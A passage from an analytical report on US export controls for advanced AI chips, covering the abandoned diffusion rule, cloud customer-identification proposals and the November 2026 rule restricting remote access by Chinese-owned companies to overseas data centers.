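Finkle also complained that the Biden administration had drafted the rule in secret. BIS said it had spent the previous year consulting other departments, intelligence agencies and technical experts. But it did not publish a proposal for comment first, because ECRA exempts export control rules from the usual requirement to do so.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered to take comments after issuing the rule, and said that the four-month delay would let companies respond before they had to comply. But comments were due on May 15, the same day that compliance began, so BIS could not have read the last ones, let alone acted on them, before the requirements applied. The docket records 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The administration abandoned the rule two days before the deadline.

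The text also shows signs of hurried drafting. One provision refers to a paragraph (b)(4) that does not exist, and another calls the small-order exception by the wrong name. BIS could easily have corrected these errors. But the unequal treatment of allies was deliberate, and more drafting time would have changed it only if BIS had also been willing to listen.

### Unenforced but still on the books

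In May 2025, the administration promised to repeal the rule through a Federal Register notice and to issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies waited 18 months for both the notice and the replacement.

In the meantime, exporters had three pieces of guidance that BIS issued with the announcement. One was the warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. In another, BIS explained that exporters might need a license if they knew that chips would train AI models for Chinese companies with military or weapons uses. The last listed signs of diversion, such as a buyer whose data center might not have enough power to run the chips it had ordered. None of this created a new general license requirement, so a seller dealing with Malaysia again had to judge the customer mostly for itself.

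The rule's text stayed in the EAR, where it caused confusion. As written, the regulations still required a license for a large sale of H100s to Poland, and companies that sold without one were relying on a public promise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also kept using parts of the rule. The instruction to state each item's total TPP on a license application came from the rule and was still in force in August 2026. In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for the H200 by amending a paragraph from the diffusion rule.

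### Did Chinese subsidiaries need licenses?

The most serious confusion was about companies outside China with Chinese owners. For the more powerful chips, the diffusion rule had folded the November 2023 license requirement for sales to these companies into a new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters began to ask whether the older one still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia might be able to buy Nvidia's best chips without a license.

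BIS did not answer publicly for about a year. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS published its answer two days later, on a Sunday. Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) called it "a rare weekend release".

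The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the license requirement had applied throughout. The requirement predated the diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered it. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials nevertheless spent the week arguing over whether their own policy had created a loophole.

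BIS's reading was slightly better. The requirement for a license to ship these chips to China itself had moved into the same sentence of the regulations. If the May 2025 announcement had suspended the whole sentence, companies could have shipped H100s directly to Shanghai without a license, and no sensible exporter believed that. But when BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, it didn't list the older requirements within it that were still in effect, so exporters had to work out from the history of the regulations which part of the sentence still applied.

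The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that questions from industry had prompted the clarification. A cautious company could have asked BIS or applied for a license anyway, but less cautious companies had an argument for going ahead and a strong commercial incentive to accept it.

It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies obtained this way. One unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware. That guess exceeds Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. Even a much smaller number would be embarrassing, because BIS had cited purchases by Chinese subsidiaries as a reason for the diffusion rule.

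Hogan Lovells, another law firm, noted that the guidance let data centers with unlicensed chips keep using them "until further notice". BIS limited this relief to "bona fide" operators and did not extend it to the companies that had sold the chips. It referred readers to its procedure for disclosing their own violations.

### Was the replacement simpler?

When reports suggested that the Commerce Department was preparing something similar to the diffusion rule, the department again condemned the rule, calling it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous," and promised not to return to it. Tom's Hardware observed that some of the rumored replacements would have been even more burdensome.

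The rule that finally removed most of the diffusion rule in November 2026 is narrower, and most countries no longer face a national quota. But it kept American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips worldwide and added license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries because of diversion. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (January 2025) had predicted that the concerns behind the diffusion rule would keep motivating Trump's officials. That prediction was right about diversion but not about the quotas.

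For sales to Malaysia, the requirements changed as follows:

| Buyer in Malaysia | Before 2025 | Diffusion rule as written | May 2025 to November 2026, in practice | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, 800 H100s | no license | no license, but a certificate and notice to BIS | no license | license |
| Malaysian-owned, 20,000 H100s | no license | license under the national quota, or approved operator status | no license | license |
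| Chinese-owned | license | license, with denial presumed | license, though some exporters doubted it until May 2026 | license |

For the 800-chip order, the present rule is stricter than the diffusion rule, which the administration called overreaching. The Malaysian company now has to wait for a license, whereas under the diffusion rule it could have signed a certificate. A buyer in Poland, Switzerland or Mexico is better off because it generally needs no license for an order of any size, unless it has owners in an embargoed country or plans to serve customers from one.

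The complaint about haste applies at least as well to the diffusion rule's replacement, since exporters had less warning of it. BIS gave companies 120 days to prepare for the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS filed the replacement for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and put it into effect on November 19, with comments due two months later.

Chip makers probably still prefer what happened over BIS's three-year timetable, because for 18 months they could sell to most of the world without a license or a quota. A Malaysian company that had started building a data center in that period might have preferred the timetable.

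## Can cloud companies be required to identify their customers?

Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet, often to customers who have given little more than an email address and a means of payment. In January 2024, a year before the diffusion rule, BIS proposed requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large AI models. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) counted 522 comments on the proposal. The cloud industry objected to almost every part of it.

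### Two orders in one proposal

The proposal carried out two presidential orders with different purposes. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, was aimed at hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, Executive Order 14110, added the reports on AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act rather than ECRA. The emergency powers act lets a president regulate certain foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

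The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) defined a provider as any American person or company that offered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. Providers included American resellers. A foreign reseller was a foreign person or company that opened an account to resell the service.

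Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program explaining how it collected customers' details, verified the identities of foreign customers and kept the records. It would have had to certify the program to BIS every year. The Commerce Secretary could have exempted a provider from these requirements by approving its methods for detecting abuse, but the provider would still have had to report AI training.

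Those reports would have been due within 15 days. They would have included the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the chip model and the customer's security practices. BIS did not say how large a model had to be, and planned to settle that later in "interpretive rules". The 2023 order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the proposal did not repeat. BIS later used the same number for model weights in the diffusion rule.

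The Secretary could also have ordered providers to refuse or restrict certain accounts. An order could apply to a foreign person with a pattern of using American servers for attacks, or to customers from a whole country where many people did so. BIS was inconsistent about timing, writing in its introduction that these orders would take effect 30 days after publication but giving providers at least 180 days to act in the regulation itself. Six months is a long time to leave a hacker's account open, especially since BIS had complained that hackers can replace their servers quickly.

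### One account, through a reseller

Suppose a 20-person hosting company in Ohio sells server space through a reseller in Nairobi, and a Kenyan software firm wants to rent one server for $20 a month. Three people own the firm, with shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the 10 percent owner runs it.

Before any sale, the Ohio company would have needed its own program and a certification on file with BIS. It would also have had to tell BIS about the reseller and make sure the reseller had a written program.

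The reseller would then have asked the firm for its name, address, country of incorporation, payment details, email, telephone number and the IP addresses from which it used the account. It would have needed similar details about all three owners, because two held at least 25 percent and the third probably had "substantial control", a term that BIS had not yet defined. The reseller would have checked these identities with documents such as passports, or by another method set out in its program. If the checks failed, it could have refused the account or allowed limited use while it kept trying to verify them. It would have kept the records for two years after the firm closed the account or last used it.

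On the most natural reading of the rule, the Ohio company would not itself have had to check the Kenyan firm, because its customer was the reseller. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members include hosting companies and data centers, feared that resellers would have to give their customer lists to their suppliers. The rule did not clearly require this for ordinary accounts, but a report on AI training would have included the customer's name and gone to the Ohio company, then to BIS.

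The Ohio company would still have been responsible for the reseller's conduct, however. If it knew that the reseller was neglecting its program and had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship, which would also have cut off the reseller's honest customers. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, while the account in this example would bring in $240 a year.

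### Thirty-nine dollars or a million?

BIS estimated that checking one new account would take 20 minutes and cost $39. Its figures for a small provider with a foreign reseller and 100 new accounts a year add up to about $27,000 at the start and $14,600 a year after that. It expected all providers together to spend between $271,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know whether the rule would apply to 25 companies or 1,837.

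The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that one of its members estimated that setting up a program would cost a smaller company more than $1 million and require at least a year of engineering work. It also cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days to finish one.

The $1 million figure comes from a single unnamed company that had a reason to estimate high. But BIS's estimate was too low, because it counted only the time of managers and lawyers and left out the cost of rebuilding a sign-up page, paying an identity-checking service and storing passport scans securely.

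The bank comparison is less convincing. Most banks in the survey had between 500 and 3,000 people working on these checks and completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. At a bank with 1,000 such employees and 3,000 reviews a month, each employee would complete three, which suggests that the reviews cover complicated corporate clients rather than people renting a small server. Still, a company that earns $240 a year from an account could not afford even the cheapest of those reviews.

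BIS also assumed that no provider would open more than 1,000 affected accounts a year, although it acknowledged that four large companies dominate the market. A provider that opened a million would spend $39 million at BIS's estimated cost per account. BIS also made a mistake in estimating the government's costs. It gave a total of $409,200, but the numbers it said it had multiplied come to about $1.02 million.

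### Who would have been covered?

The numbers were uncertain partly because the definition was unclear. It covered services that let customers run software that was "not predefined", a phrase BIS did not explain. The Coalition warned that a broad reading could cover blog hosts and virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's internet traffic. It said a Census category with more than 17,000 companies fitted the definition better than the one BIS had used.

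A blog host could argue that the definition does not cover it because its users write posts and do not install programs. BIS weakened that argument by stating that the definition included content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers, and services that look up internet addresses. Customers of those services do not usually install their own software either. BSA, a software industry group, asked BIS to explicitly exclude ready-made software and development platforms, and to consider handling the cyber and AI orders separately.

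The proposal limited the identification requirement to foreign customers, but providers would also have had to check people who said they were American, since a foreign hacker could falsely claim to live in the United States. It required "reasonable due diligence" on such claims without explaining how much was enough. Faced with large fines, many providers would probably have asked everyone for identification.

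### How cloud companies differ from banks

The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared the identification program to the ones banks have had for many years. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that banks were a poor model, because a bank sees who paid whom and how much, while a cloud company generally cannot see what its customers do on their machines. Banks also have clear triggers for some reports, an agency experienced in reading them and legal protection when they file, and cloud companies had no equivalent.

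Part of this criticism was aimed at suspicious-activity reports, which BIS's proposal asked for comments on but did not require. The objection applies more strongly to the reports on AI training, which would have depended on what the customer was doing and not just on who it was.

### What a provider can see

The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security* says that providers generally cannot see customers' workloads, for privacy and security reasons, and so cannot examine a model or how its developer trains it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition went further, saying that providers have "no way of knowing" when customers train AI models. BIS had assumed that providers could tell, since its certification form asked each one to describe its tools for detecting large training runs.

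Providers do know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they send the bills. That is enough to rule out nearly everyone. Take a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a full year and runs them at their peak 16-bit speed without a pause:

1,000 chips × 989 trillion operations per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is less than a third of 10²⁶, so a provider could be sure, without looking at the customer's data, that this customer had not crossed the threshold on its machines.

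For the few customers above that level, billing records show only that a large training run was possible. The chips might instead have been running a finished model for millions of users. Heavy traffic between machines can suggest training but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't show whether the model could help hackers. The provider would have to ask the customer. The Coalition wanted BIS to let providers rely on the answer, which would have made the duty workable but let dishonest customers evade it easily by lying.

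### Would false names have defeated it?

ITIF expected that the people the government most wanted to find would use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that someone else had already verified. The US-China Business Council added that hackers working for governments were the most likely to pass as Americans.

Opponents also cited a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president. The report concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and might expand the market for stolen identities. But the committee noted that nobody had shown it any rigorous study of the alternatives, so its conclusion was the informed opinion of an industry that would have had to do the checks.

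The smuggling cases support the objection. Hao Global and Janford Realtor were American companies, and the proposal exempted accounts if the customer and all its main owners were American. Hao Global had Chinese funding, but a check of its owners might not have revealed this, since a company's funders don't necessarily own it.

The large cloud companies preferred to look for suspicious behavior. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse*, Microsoft and Google Cloud had told BIS that they already took measures against abuse. The proposed exemption was meant to reward such measures, but BIS could revoke it at any time. The US-China Business Council said this left companies little incentive to apply.

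### Privacy and lost customers

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that large stores of identity records would attract hackers and government demands. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was concerned that people under repressive governments who depend on private networks and file storage would have to identify themselves or lose those services.

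The US-China Business Council raised a narrower, legal objection. It pointed out that the Stored Communications Act bars cloud providers from disclosing customer records to the government without legal process, with certain exceptions. The proposal mostly avoided this problem for ordinary accounts, because providers would have kept customers' names and sent BIS only descriptions and totals. But providers would have had to include customers' names in the AI reports they sent to BIS. The Council thought none of the exceptions would help, but ITIF listed customer consent among them, and a provider could ask for that consent in its contract.

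Amazon Web Services predicted that the rule would drive customers to foreign providers or to their own less secure computers (Friedman 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). The US-China Business Council said Huawei and Alibaba would probably benefit, especially in emerging markets. ITIF expected trouble in Europe, where France already restricts American cloud companies over fears that the US government could obtain the data they hold.

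None of them estimated how much business American companies would lose. Those companies could lose customers who wanted ordinary storage or web hosting, since many foreign companies sell those. In 2024 they were much less likely to lose a customer that needed thousands of advanced AI chips, which Chinese cloud companies could not legally buy.

### The case for checking

BIS wanted investigators with a court order to be able to find a customer's name, payment record and internet addresses, because a foreign reseller might otherwise have kept no records. It did not expect identity checks to stop every hacker. Even a false identity can help investigators, because criminals reuse cards, addresses and telephone numbers. The fact that skilled hackers will lie is therefore a weaker objection to record-keeping than to the claim that checks would prevent attacks.

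When BIS first asked for views in 2021, it received 21 comments, many of which supported record-keeping across a broad range of services. Some asked it not to allow any exemptions. But BIS admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits, and it did not estimate how many investigations had failed because the customer's name was missing. This was a serious gap in a proposal that, by BIS's own estimate, might have cost $172 million a year.

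The case for the AI reports was different because they would have shown officials who was training the largest models on American machines, without requiring anyone to get permission first. Chip controls gave BIS information about hardware that crossed a border, but a foreign developer could rent the same hardware in Virginia without telling the government.

### What became of the proposal

Akin Gump's lawyers expected a final rule, but BIS had not issued one when President Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and revoked the 2023 order. The revocation removed the presidential instruction to require the AI reports and the checks by foreign resellers.

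Trump's own 2021 order remained in force. The White House (2025) continued the national emergency behind it that March, and the president has since extended the emergency to April 1, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). BIS could therefore still require American providers to identify foreign customers, but it does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal. It has since returned to customer checks through export control law instead. In January 2026 it made screening of remote users a condition of H200 sales to China, and the November 2026 rule on remote access depends on who customers' parent companies are.

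### Would a high threshold have helped?

Several critics of the proposal wanted a narrower requirement rather than none. Microsoft argued for "targeted" checks that collected less data (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition suggested that how much checking a service needed should depend partly on the level of computing power.

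Suppose BIS had required checks only on customers who rented enough chips to reach 10²⁶ operations within a year. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed would need about 70 million hours to do this. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the customer would pay about $140 million. Even the most expensive bank review, at $4,500, would add less than 0.01 percent to that amount.

Such a threshold would have almost completely resolved the objections about cost and scope. Blog hosts, private networks and the Ohio company would not have had to do anything, and ordinary users would have kept their privacy. A customer spending $140 million would have had little use for stolen credit cards. A provider negotiating a contract of that size can also require the customer to consent to disclosure and to state in writing what the chips are for.

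But the threshold would have defeated the purpose of the 2021 order. Hackers can do serious damage from one cheap server, which is why BIS refused to exempt small providers. BSA was right that the two orders needed to be treated separately, since a limit that suits AI training would exclude most of the accounts that worry cyber investigators.

Shell companies would also have remained a problem. In the New York smuggling case, one company allegedly bought $2.5 billion worth of servers after giving a false account of who would use them, so even customers that spend heavily may be dishonest. Providers would have had to investigate who was supplying the money, as banks do, but only for a handful of customers.

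ITIF objected that customers could stay just below any threshold, and that a fixed threshold would become less meaningful as AI improved. Nvidia's chips for China show how closely companies can design to a limit. A cloud customer can also train a model partway with one provider, save the weights and finish with a second, so that neither provider sees enough computing to file a report. BIS could have caught some of this by setting the threshold well below 10²⁶ and comparing reports from different providers, though that would have meant more paperwork.

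The proposal applied only to American providers and to foreign companies that resold their services, and changing the threshold would not have changed that. Under these rules, a German cloud company that owned H100s in Frankfurt could have rented all of them to a Chinese developer without checking anyone's identity.

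## Can renting chips abroad be controlled like exporting them?

The German company in that example would not have broken American export rules either. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing power through a grid or cloud service was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreign data center could therefore serve customers in countries to which shipping the chips required a license.

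The opinion makes sense because the EAR regulate goods, software and technical information. A customer who rents a chip sends it data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. Wiley's lawyers note that BIS took a similar view of software. A company could let foreigners use a program on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

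BIS wrote the first opinion more than 13 years before it restricted AI chip exports to China. After October 2022 the opinions mattered much more, because a Shanghai company that could not buy H100s could rent them in Jakarta. Rentals to companies with military or weapons uses were risky after BIS's May 2025 guidance, but an ordinary commercial developer could rent as many chips as it could pay for.

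### The INF Tech rental

The best-known case is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the company was remotely using about 2,300 leading chips, and calls the cloud "a largely unregulated channel". The chips were Nvidia Blackwells in an Indonesian data center, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by Introl, a data-center contractor.

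Nvidia's B200, one of the Blackwell chips, has a TPP of about 36,000. If INF Tech rented B200s, their combined TPP was about 83 million (2,300 × 36,000), equivalent to more than 5,200 H100s. A Chinese company would have needed a license to buy Blackwells for use in China, and BIS would almost certainly have refused it.

A Chinese company needed only a rental contract to use chips in Indonesia, while the smugglers in the New York case allegedly needed false paperwork, unmarked boxes and dummy servers to get chips into China.

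### What the House bill would change

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under ECRA, so that BIS could require a license for the rental itself. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, Introl reported. The Senate does not appear to have passed it as of early December.

The House wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips. Three days after its vote, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its more lenient licensing policy for the H200, which made it easier for those companies to buy that chip. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, thought the two developments sent "mixed signals" (IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*).

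BIS acted before the Senate did. Its November 2026 rule regulates the supply of chips to the data center, which ECRA already covers, rather than the rental itself. Wiley's lawyers therefore say the rule narrows BIS's old position but does not entirely overturn it.

This approach appears to leave a gap inside the United States. The rule applies to exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. An American company that buys chips and installs them in Virginia does none of these, so a Chinese developer could apparently still rent them there. BIS described the problem as data centers "in third countries". The House bill could close the gap because it would cover access to chips wherever they are.

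### The license requirement for data centers

The license requirement applies when a data center provides more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832), to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. More than 20 countries are embargoed, including China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong.

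The threshold is about 333 B200s, or 42 eight-chip servers. INF Tech's reported rental would have been almost seven times that.

According to Morrison Foerster, what matters is whether the data center as a whole exceeds the threshold. A supplier could therefore need a license for chips that other customers will use. These examples assume a data center outside the five countries that BIS added to its list:

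| Situation | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A Japanese operator orders 5,000 H100s and has no customers from embargoed countries | no |
| It has promised 1,000 of the 5,000 to a Shanghai company | yes, apparently for the whole order |
| It switches 1,000 of them to a Shanghai company a year after delivery | yes |
| It has two unconnected sites, each renting 500 H100s to Chinese companies | no |
| It links the two sites | yes |

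The third row works because the EAR count a change in how someone uses an item as a transfer within a country, even if the item never moves. The operator then needs the license.

The last two rows depend on what BIS calls "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Each site in the example provides about 7.9 million TPP to Chinese companies, but together they provide 15.8 million. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

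That advice is a legitimate way to comply, but it also shows how an operator could avoid the rule. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects. If each opened and rented 757 H100s to Chinese companies without linking to any other project, they would rent out almost 89,000 chips in total. This is an extreme case, since some projects have the same owner and BIS can now attach conditions to many chip sales to Malaysia. In countries where sales need no license, BIS has fewer opportunities to intervene.

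Separate sites are less of a problem if the aim is to prevent the training of large models. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A developer could try to combine several unlinked sites over the internet, but the constant exchange of results would make this slow and difficult. Separate sites work well for running finished models, because each can answer different users.

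TPP also measures speed, not the amount of work done. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold, while one that rents 1,000 for a day gets 24,000 and exceeds it, unless BIS averages use over time. A limit on chip-hours would be closer to what matters for training, but operators would have to keep a running total. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as important subjects for comments.

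### Two exceptions that depend on trust

The EAR normally do not apply to a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of American parts by value. The rule removes this "de minimis" allowance for the covered chips if the company knows about a prohibited use, so an operator cannot avoid the control by buying servers that a foreign company assembled mostly from foreign parts.

According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the BIS rule exempts recommendation systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. A Chinese-owned shopping app could therefore keep renting chips abroad to suggest products.

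The exemption avoids disrupting a large and mostly harmless business, but it is hard to police. The same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Cloud companies told BIS in 2024 that they cannot see their customers' workloads. If so, they have to rely on customers' word that their work qualifies.

### Services that were already running

Some operators were renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule.

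Suppose an operator in Japan has a three-year contract to rent 2,000 H100s to a company in Shenzhen. The operator can apply for a license, take back at least 1,243 of the chips, or continue and risk losing future supplies. It may owe compensation if it breaks the contract, although a carefully drafted contract would allow it to stop when the law changes.

The operator also needs BIS to decide in time. BIS took an average of 62 days to decide on an application in 2025, and at that pace the operator would have to apply by December 17. Many applications involving China take much longer, so even an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline for obtaining a license. BIS could fix this by letting existing services continue while it considers their applications.

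The rule includes a threat because BIS has limited power over these services. If the chips are already installed and their use does not change, there may be no new export or transfer for BIS to license. Its main leverage is over the operator's next chip order. This should work well on a company that plans to keep expanding, since it will want newer Nvidia chips within a few years, but a company that exists to serve one Chinese customer has much less to lose.

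The rule also contains statements about whether earlier rentals were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". An operator accused over past rentals could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and Wiley states that export controls did not bar such remote access before the rule. A company that followed BIS's published position would have a strong complaint if BIS now treated the same conduct as a violation.

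BIS would have a better argument against some rentals than others. A data center operator that knowingly trained models for a Chinese weapons maker may have needed a license under the older rules on military uses. BIS might also argue that a customer with sole control of an entire data center was the real recipient of the chips, even if the contract called the arrangement a rental. Neither argument would make every large rental to a Chinese company illegal.

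Operators had some warning that the policy might change. Wiley's lawyers call the rule "long-awaited", and the House had voted overwhelmingly for restrictions ten months earlier. Companies that signed long contracts after that vote took an obvious risk. But operators had only three days to study the 132-page rule before it took effect.

BIS did not write the rule alone, which may make those details harder to settle. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Companies will take their questions to BIS, whose officials may have to ask the Treasury Department or the National Security Council what a passage means.

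### Five more countries

The new license requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. The rule exempts qualifying American-owned buyers, subject to monthly reports, so an American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia without waiting for a license, but a Malaysian competitor must wait for one. The separate limit on serving Chinese companies still applies, so the American company must also check who rents its chips.

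BIS has some reason to treat American companies differently, because it can inspect their records and punish them more easily than it can a foreign firm. But the Texas and Florida smugglers used American companies, so American ownership is weak evidence of honesty. BIS would do better to reserve the exclusion for established companies whose finances it can check.

Singapore shows why sales figures can mislead. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that the country accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global revenue in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were for use there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. A large share of the paperwork therefore passes through a place where American officers cannot find the goods, though this does not show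 that the remaining chips went to China.

Wong expected some effect on this trade but thought Singapore could manage it. He was more concerned about companies that use chips locally. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reported that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. She met Kessler on November 17, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements.

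Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. But Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he was also waiting for Washington to officially communicate the requirements before he notified the 117 approved projects. The rule took effect the next day. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer guidance and support for companies.

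Two weeks later, it was still unclear what Malaysia had accepted. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that chips American companies produce in Malaysia could go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not accept the same condition for Chinese or other foreign companies. But the law firms describe the rule's licensing requirement for Malaysia as applying to advanced chips going into the country. Anwar may have been describing a separate part of the trade negotiations, or he may have misunderstood the rule.

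China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Should renting count as exporting?

BIS presented the rule as treating remote access more like physical shipments. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, since a developer can train the same model on an H100 in Johor as on one in Shanghai and then copy it home.

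Renting also gives the supplier more control than selling. An operator can cut off a customer's account within minutes, but the US government can't switch off a chip that is already in China. Cutting off access is useful against a customer that needs the chips every day to run a service, but much less useful once the customer has finished training a model and downloaded it.

Kevin Kurland, a former senior export enforcement official, and other experts at CSIS discussed the rule's effects on industry and on competition with China (Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). These concerns can conflict. Refusing a Chinese customer may slow its training, but the data center loses rent and Nvidia may lose chip sales. If the customer turns to Huawei instead, the United States also loses the ability to cut the customer off.

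The administration's licensing of the H200 makes its position harder to explain. By May 2026, BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips for companies with Chinese ties, more than 1,100 times the remote-access threshold. It is hard to describe renting out 1,000 older H100s in Japan as more dangerous than delivering several hundred thousand H200s to Chinese companies. The two policies do not contradict each other legally, because both let BIS decide case by case.

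### Can an operator know who the parent is?

Sometimes it is easy to find out where a customer is based. A basic company search would have shown that INF Tech was a Shanghai company. It is harder when a customer appears to come from somewhere else.

Suppose a software company registered in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns it, a fund owns 60 percent of the holding company, and a manufacturer in Shenzhen owns the fund. The operator renting out the chips would have to trace three layers of ownership to find the Chinese parent. Company registers in some places do not publish owners, so the operator would have to ask the customer for documents and decide whether to believe them.

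A start-up might also move its registered office and chief executive from Beijing to Singapore while most of its engineers stay in China. If the start-up has no Chinese parent company, the operator has to decide which office is really the headquarters.

The rule's introduction broadens the task by requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). For example, the operator is supposed to look for a Chinese investor's 10 percent stake in a French company. Such an investor would normally be neither the company's parent nor in control of it, so the stake would not by itself trigger the license requirement.

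Operators can afford these checks on large customers. Renting out 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would bring in about $17.5 million a year, so an operator can spend several thousand dollars on lawyers and investigators to find out who is behind the contract. Data center developers often sign up major tenants before they build, so a chip supplier can also ask who those tenants are before it ships the chips.

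An operator could concentrate on its biggest contracts, so long as it kept track of how much computing power its unidentified customers used. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s and has reliably identified the customers who use 9,400 of them, none of whom are Chinese. Even if Chinese companies rented the other 600, their total would be below the threshold.

Resellers make rentals harder to control. An operator might rent 2,000 chips to a company in Thailand that divides them among its own customers. Morrison Foerster describes the control as covering computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies, so adding an intermediary should not avoid the license requirement. But the operator may have no contract with the final customers and no right to know their names. It would have to require those names as a condition of the rental and then trust the reseller's list.

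The chip supplier knows even less. Its duty depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction, when the data center may still be half empty. If an apparently honest operator has no Chinese customers at the time of the sale but signs one a year later, the supplier has probably complied with the rule. The operator is then responsible for the change of use, but BIS can punish the operator only if BIS finds out about it.

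### Could BIS detect a breach?

A prohibited rental is harder to detect than a smuggled server. No hardware crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to stop. An inspector who visits the data center can find every chip in place, because the violation is that a prohibited customer is using them remotely.

BIS would need contracts, invoices and account records. Payments from China would be a warning sign, as would a newly formed customer with no employees and a $17 million rental bill. Internet connection records might show users in China, but a dishonest customer could route its traffic through another country. A connection from Beijing might also belong to a French company's Chinese employee working from home, which would not by itself make the company Chinese.

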